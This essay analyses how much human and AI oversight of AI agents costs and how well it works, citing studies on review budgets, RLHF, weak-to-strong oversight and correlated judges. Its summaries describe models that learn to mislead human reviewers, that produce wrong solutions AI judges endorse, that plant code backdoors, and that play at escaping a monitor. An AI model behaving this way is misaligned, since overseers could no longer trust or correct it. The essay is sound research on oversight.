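Ordering by risk makes better use of each hour, but the review time needed still grows with volume. If the agent's actions grow tenfold, so does the number of high-risk ones. Reviewers who still have time for only 360 must either raise the threshold or ask for more hours. In the example, the 3,600 actions with the highest scores would include 80 faulty ones. Unless the score can also rank the risks within that group, the reviewers would find about eight of them, as before, and 92 of the 100 faulty actions would go ahead.

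### What human review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable cost of running a bank's customer-service agent. Tokens, the units AI companies charge for when the agent uses their models, make up only 20–25%. Halving the price of tokens would cut the variable cost by about 10–12%, while halving the cost of oversight would cut it by 35–37%.

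For agents that open accounts for new bank customers, McKinsey expects specialists in risk and other areas to review 10–20% of runs. If the same share applied to the customer-service agent, one human review would cost about 15 to 30 times as much as the tokens for one run. McKinsey doesn't explain how it arrived at its figures, and it sells advice on this subject, so they are rough guides at best.

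Agents can save a lot of money even when human oversight makes up most of the cost that remains. McKinsey estimates that agents could reduce the total cost of opening an account from about $50–150 to $10–30 per customer, with two to four teams of people overseeing them. But these teams' work grows with the number of accounts unless they review a smaller share of them.

The balance is different in programming, where agents use many more tokens. Developers at the company He and colleagues studied used an average of $856 of Claude Code each in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. At $100 an hour, about 12 minutes of a reviewer's time would cost the same.

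McKinsey advises companies to redesign their work so that fewer cases need human attention and the remaining reviews are simpler. The effect on oversight quality depends on which cases people stop reviewing. Pan argues that banks should measure how often reviewers at a human checkpoint catch a serious problem or change what the agent does, and how often the checkpoint only adds delay. He would still let a bank keep a checkpoint where reviewers rarely intervene if the bank needs it for accountability.

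*READY or Not*, from the data company Scale AI, proposes a way to measure this burden before deployment. The company first runs an agent on representative cases and tries out different rules for sending its work to a person. It then picks the rule that minimises cost C while keeping reliability R at or above a target Y:

minimise C(rule) subject to R(rule) ≥ Y.

Here C includes human time as well as AI costs. The company then tests the chosen rule on new cases, since a rule can look good only because it fits the cases used to select it. The resulting profile lists reliability, the share of cases people must review, and cost. By default, all failures count equally, but a company can add a limit on severe losses, which matters when one mistake can do more damage than a hundred others.

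The paper demonstrates this with 750 audits of medical records, in which an agent might decide whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agent gives its confidence in each verdict, and the rule determines which verdicts a clinician reviews. Two systems had nearly the same accuracy, but people had to review 39.2% of cases with the first and 29.6% with the second. At 10,000 audits a month, that is 3,920 reviews with the first and 2,960 with the second. If each review took ten minutes, the second system would save 160 hours a month.

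Even this saving would disappear as volume grew. A hospital that switched to the second system would be back to 3,920 reviews a month once its audits had grown by about 32%. The target in this example was also only 76%, so up to one audit in four could still be wrong. To get fewer errors from the same agent, a hospital would have to send more cases to its clinicians.

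## Does the saving hold when the AI is more capable than its overseers?

When an AI system misreads a filing or overlooks a page by accident, the mistake has no special connection to what its reviewer tends to overlook, but training a system for human approval can create that connection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. A wrong answer that the raters would accept therefore scores as high as a right one.

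Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and its reviewers would accept 30 of them. If training eliminates half of the 70 they would reject and none of the 30 they would accept, 65 wrong answers remain. The model has improved, but the reviewers' miss rate has risen from 30% to 46%, even though they are as careful as before. Training may also make individual wrong answers more convincing.

A checker that is less capable than the system it checks may also be unable to confirm a fault that an assistant points out. With obfuscated arguments, the checker may know that there is a fault but be unable to find it.

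### Reviewers' accuracy before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of training for approval on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers and didn't tell reviewers whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

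| Task and source of the ratings | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy. The figures for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so reviewers accepted wrong answers to the same questions more often after training.

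Reviewers tried at least as hard on work produced after RLHF as on work produced before it. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both cases. They spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. At these speeds, reviewing 100 wrong programs would take about 15 hours in either case, but reviewers would reject 70 of those written before RLHF and only 52 of those written after it. They would therefore spend about 18 minutes for each wrong program they rejected, up from 13.

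The experiment is two years old, and its models were tiny by current standards. For programming, the researchers used two simple tests in place of human ratings because they had found that reviewers mostly relied on such tests. Reviewers had no AI help, so the results don't show whether AI critiques would have restored their accuracy. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. As a possible remedy, *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of an answer so that training feedback benefits from hindsight.

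Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF models. A detector's success on planted misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that it will catch problems that arise by accident.

A model trained with AI judges still has an incentive to exploit their weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a small model based on the average verdict of four models, including itself, on whether its solutions were correct. The small model learned to produce incorrect solutions that most of the judges endorsed.

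### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well weaker models can oversee stronger ones. They measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one model's rating is D points below another's, its expected share of wins is

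1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

At a gap of 400 points, users would prefer the weaker model's answer about once in 11 comparisons.

The researchers then had models play four games, in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out through discussion which other player is secretly working against them.
- In Debate, one model judges a debate between two others.
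- In Backdoor Code, one model adds a hidden fault to a program and another decides whether the program looks suspicious.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays its monitor. A third model narrates and decides whether the system escaped.

Each model received separate ratings for how well it played each side. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating these ratings to general capability and used them to estimate the overseer's chance of success at a 400-point gap:

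| Game | Estimated success of oversight | Change as models became more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improved, debaters stayed about the same |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improved, overseers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improved, attackers faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitors improved, escaping systems stayed about the same |

Debate gave almost no useful information at this gap. Its figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. More capable judges did better, however, on most of the question sets tested.

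These estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees one that is slightly more capable, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a game favours neither side when both models are equally capable, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill. One step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together. If the game instead gives overseers an 800-point advantage, one step succeeds 91% of the time and two steps together succeed 94% of the time. Nesting helps in the second case only because the game already favours the overseer.

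Nested oversight would save people a great deal of time, since they would have to check only the first and weakest model. But they could not explain later judgements from their own understanding, and developers would have to repeat the process for new models. If each round has a 10% chance of failure, the chance that every round has succeeded drops below half after seven rounds.

The percentages are rough. No people took part in the games, the researchers told the models to deceive, and the faults in the programs were often obvious to humans. The games simulated only single steps of oversight, so errors could build up differently in a real chain. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers didn't do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers. The 10.0% estimate therefore comes from extending the fitted lines, and no overseer lost that often in the games. The results are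 better evidence that tasks differ in how well oversight scales than of the exact chance of success in any one task.

A weaker overseer should have a better chance of overseeing a stronger model if it can follow the model's reasoning, but OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Adding checkers to make up for a weak one helps more if they make different mistakes. Suppose one model does the work and another checks it, and each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, so the checker misses one in ten of the worker's errors. If both are wrong on 7%, the checker misses seven in ten, even though its accuracy is the same.

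One measure of this overlap compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here, agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of questions. In the second case, they agree on 94%, so the measure is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A score of zero means the models agree no more often than they would by chance.

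Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to include the models' confidence and whether they choose the same wrong answer. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. If this trend continues, a company that upgrades both its working model and its checker may see fewer errors, but the checker would catch a smaller share of them.

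AI judges also tend to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models decide, without an answer key, whether answers to thousands of exam questions were correct. All nine showed this tendency, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model above a Llama model, judging 71% of its answers correct against 67% for Llama. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, with 51% correct against 41%. The study shows a correlation and measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't establish that similarity causes the bias or how large the effect is in agents' work.

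More recent studies estimate how little a panel of similar judges adds. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same result. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

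independent ones. For ten judges, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would never be worth more than 1 / 0.21, or about five. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only 2.0–2.5 independent votes on three sets of language questions. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. An organisation that treats nine matching verdicts as nine separate checks would be far too confident in them.

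Adding a human reviewer could help more than adding another model, but people and models can miss the same things, as Anthropic's testers and auto mode often did. To know whether a second checker is worth adding, a company has to measure how many of the first checker's misses the second one catches, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already been trained for the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed from their supervisors'. A less capable model can therefore still teach a more capable one, although these supervisors were initially more accurate on the tasks because of their extra training.

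### Fewer training labels with more time for each

One response to these problems is to spend more human time on each training label. This fits the reading task in Wen and colleagues' experiment particularly well, because people could judge its questions when given enough time. Groups of three to five people had established the right answers without a time limit. In a further test, the researchers trained models on whether their outputs were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

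Mallen and Belrose compared ways of dividing a labelling budget across different datasets, costs and model sizes. They found that combining high-quality and low-quality labels worked better than using either alone in an important range of cases. They mention that reliable labels would be extremely expensive for code with subtle security holes.

This approach changes how people spend their time, but doesn't necessarily reduce the total. Sixty hours covers 360 labels at ten minutes each or 30 at two hours each. A mixed plan might spend half the time on 15 two-hour labels and the rest on 180 ten-minute ones. Longer reviews can detect subtler faults, but they cover fewer outputs. For a fault in 1% of outputs, the chance that a random sample includes an example falls from 97% with 360 outputs to 26% with 30. The extra time also helps only if reviewers can recognise the fault.

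### Combining what different specialists can rule out

Sometimes no single person can give the right answer, but several specialists can each rule something out. A cardiologist may be confident that a patient's symptoms don't come from heart disease without knowing what does cause them. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgements to estimate an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions:

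1. For each question, the organisation randomly chooses one of the possible answers and asks a specialist in that field whether it is right.
2. If the specialist says yes, the question has an ordinary label. If not, the specialist has ruled out one answer.
3. For the questions where a specialist ruled out an answer, the organisation counts how often the AI system avoided choosing it.
4. A formula converts this share into an estimate of accuracy.

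With K possible answers and a share q of ruled-out answers avoided, the estimate is

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

For example, a system that avoids the ruled-out answer 93.3% of the time on four-option questions has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.933 − 2, or 80%. The correction is needed because a system that answers incorrectly will often avoid the ruled-out answer by chance.

Specialists judge the question itself and don't need to see the AI's answer or argument, so a persuasive argument can't influence them. This avoids the problem Wen and colleagues measured.

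Ruling out one answer provides less information than giving the right one. For an equally precise estimate of accuracy A, the organisation needs

1 + (K − 2) / A

times as many judgements. With four options and 80% accuracy, this is 3.5 times as many, so 350 partial judgements replace 100 full ones. If a full judgement took ten minutes, partial judgements would save human time only if each took less than about three. For 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, roughly the conditions in one of their tests on Japanese financial reports, the organisation would need 71 times as many.

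Yin and his co-authors generated the specialists' judgements from known answers, so no specialist took part and they didn't measure human time. Their estimates came close to those based on ordinary labels, especially when they combined both kinds. They also used the partial judgements to guide an automatic search for better AI workflows, with good results. But the method needs multiple-choice questions and specialists who are reliable about their own fields, and it estimates average accuracy without identifying which answers are wrong. Accountability is also limited, because each specialist can explain why one answer is wrong, but possibly nobody can explain why the AI's answer is right.

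### Falling back on a safe action

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has the agent act more cautiously when its recent actions have turned out badly. At each step, the agent chooses among several actions, one of which is a safe default, such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score every action. The more an action's scores differ from those of the safe default, the larger its penalty. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

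usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how cautious it must be. After each action, the method updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − target).

Harm is 1 if the action was bad and 0 if it wasn't, the target is the acceptable share of bad actions, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With a target of 5% and η at 0.3, each bad action raises λ by 0.285 and each good one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen good actions therefore cancel one bad one, which pushes the long-run rate towards one bad action in 20. The guarantee holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past, or if someone deliberately chooses a difficult sequence of tasks.

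The experiment used 300 real software issues. One model wrote three proposed fixes for each, and the researchers told it to add a vulnerability to the most thorough fix about half the time. Ten copies of a weaker model scored the fixes:

| Rule for choosing a fix | Bad fixes accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Cautious choice, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
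| Cautious choice, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always take the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its 5% target but missed most of the possible gain in issues solved. In a text-based game with a 15% target for ethical violations, it reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's reward.

If the overseers have trouble telling a harmful action from the safe default, the method needs a larger λ, and the agent falls back on the default more often. As long as they can tell the two apart at all, a wider capability gap leads to more lost work instead of more harm. If they score the two exactly alike, increasing λ will not help.

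The overseers were models, but the method still requires feedback on whether each action turned out badly. In the experiment, the researchers had this feedback because they knew which fixes contained a planted vulnerability. A company's reviewers would have to check each action, which at ten minutes each would take 1,667 hours a week for the 10,000 actions in the earlier example. An automated judge could reduce the human time, but if it missed half the bad actions, an apparent rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 10%. The guarantee holds if the feedback is delayed or contains random errors, but not if the judge consistently misses the same faults.

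It also covers only the average rate of harm. A rate of 5 per cent over 10,000 actions means 500 harmful ones, and one of those might delete a customer database. The paper acknowledges that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and recommends monitoring individual actions as well.

### Whether AI companies use these methods

Bodkin and colleagues say there is "no documented case" of leading AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. They say this just after citing an experiment in which weaker models judged stronger ones, and the claim is plausible for methods such as debate. It is too broad if scalable oversight includes automated checks such as auto mode, OpenAI's reviewing agent and Anthropic's Claude code reviewer. They themselves note that developers are applying control techniques to running agents. These techniques are meant to work even if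 a model is trying to subvert them.

The lack of documentation is also weak evidence about whether companies use these methods in training, because people would judge debates or produce expensive labels inside the company, and outsiders would learn of it only if the company published the details. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much human time the methods take in practice or how often they fail on models more capable than their overseers.
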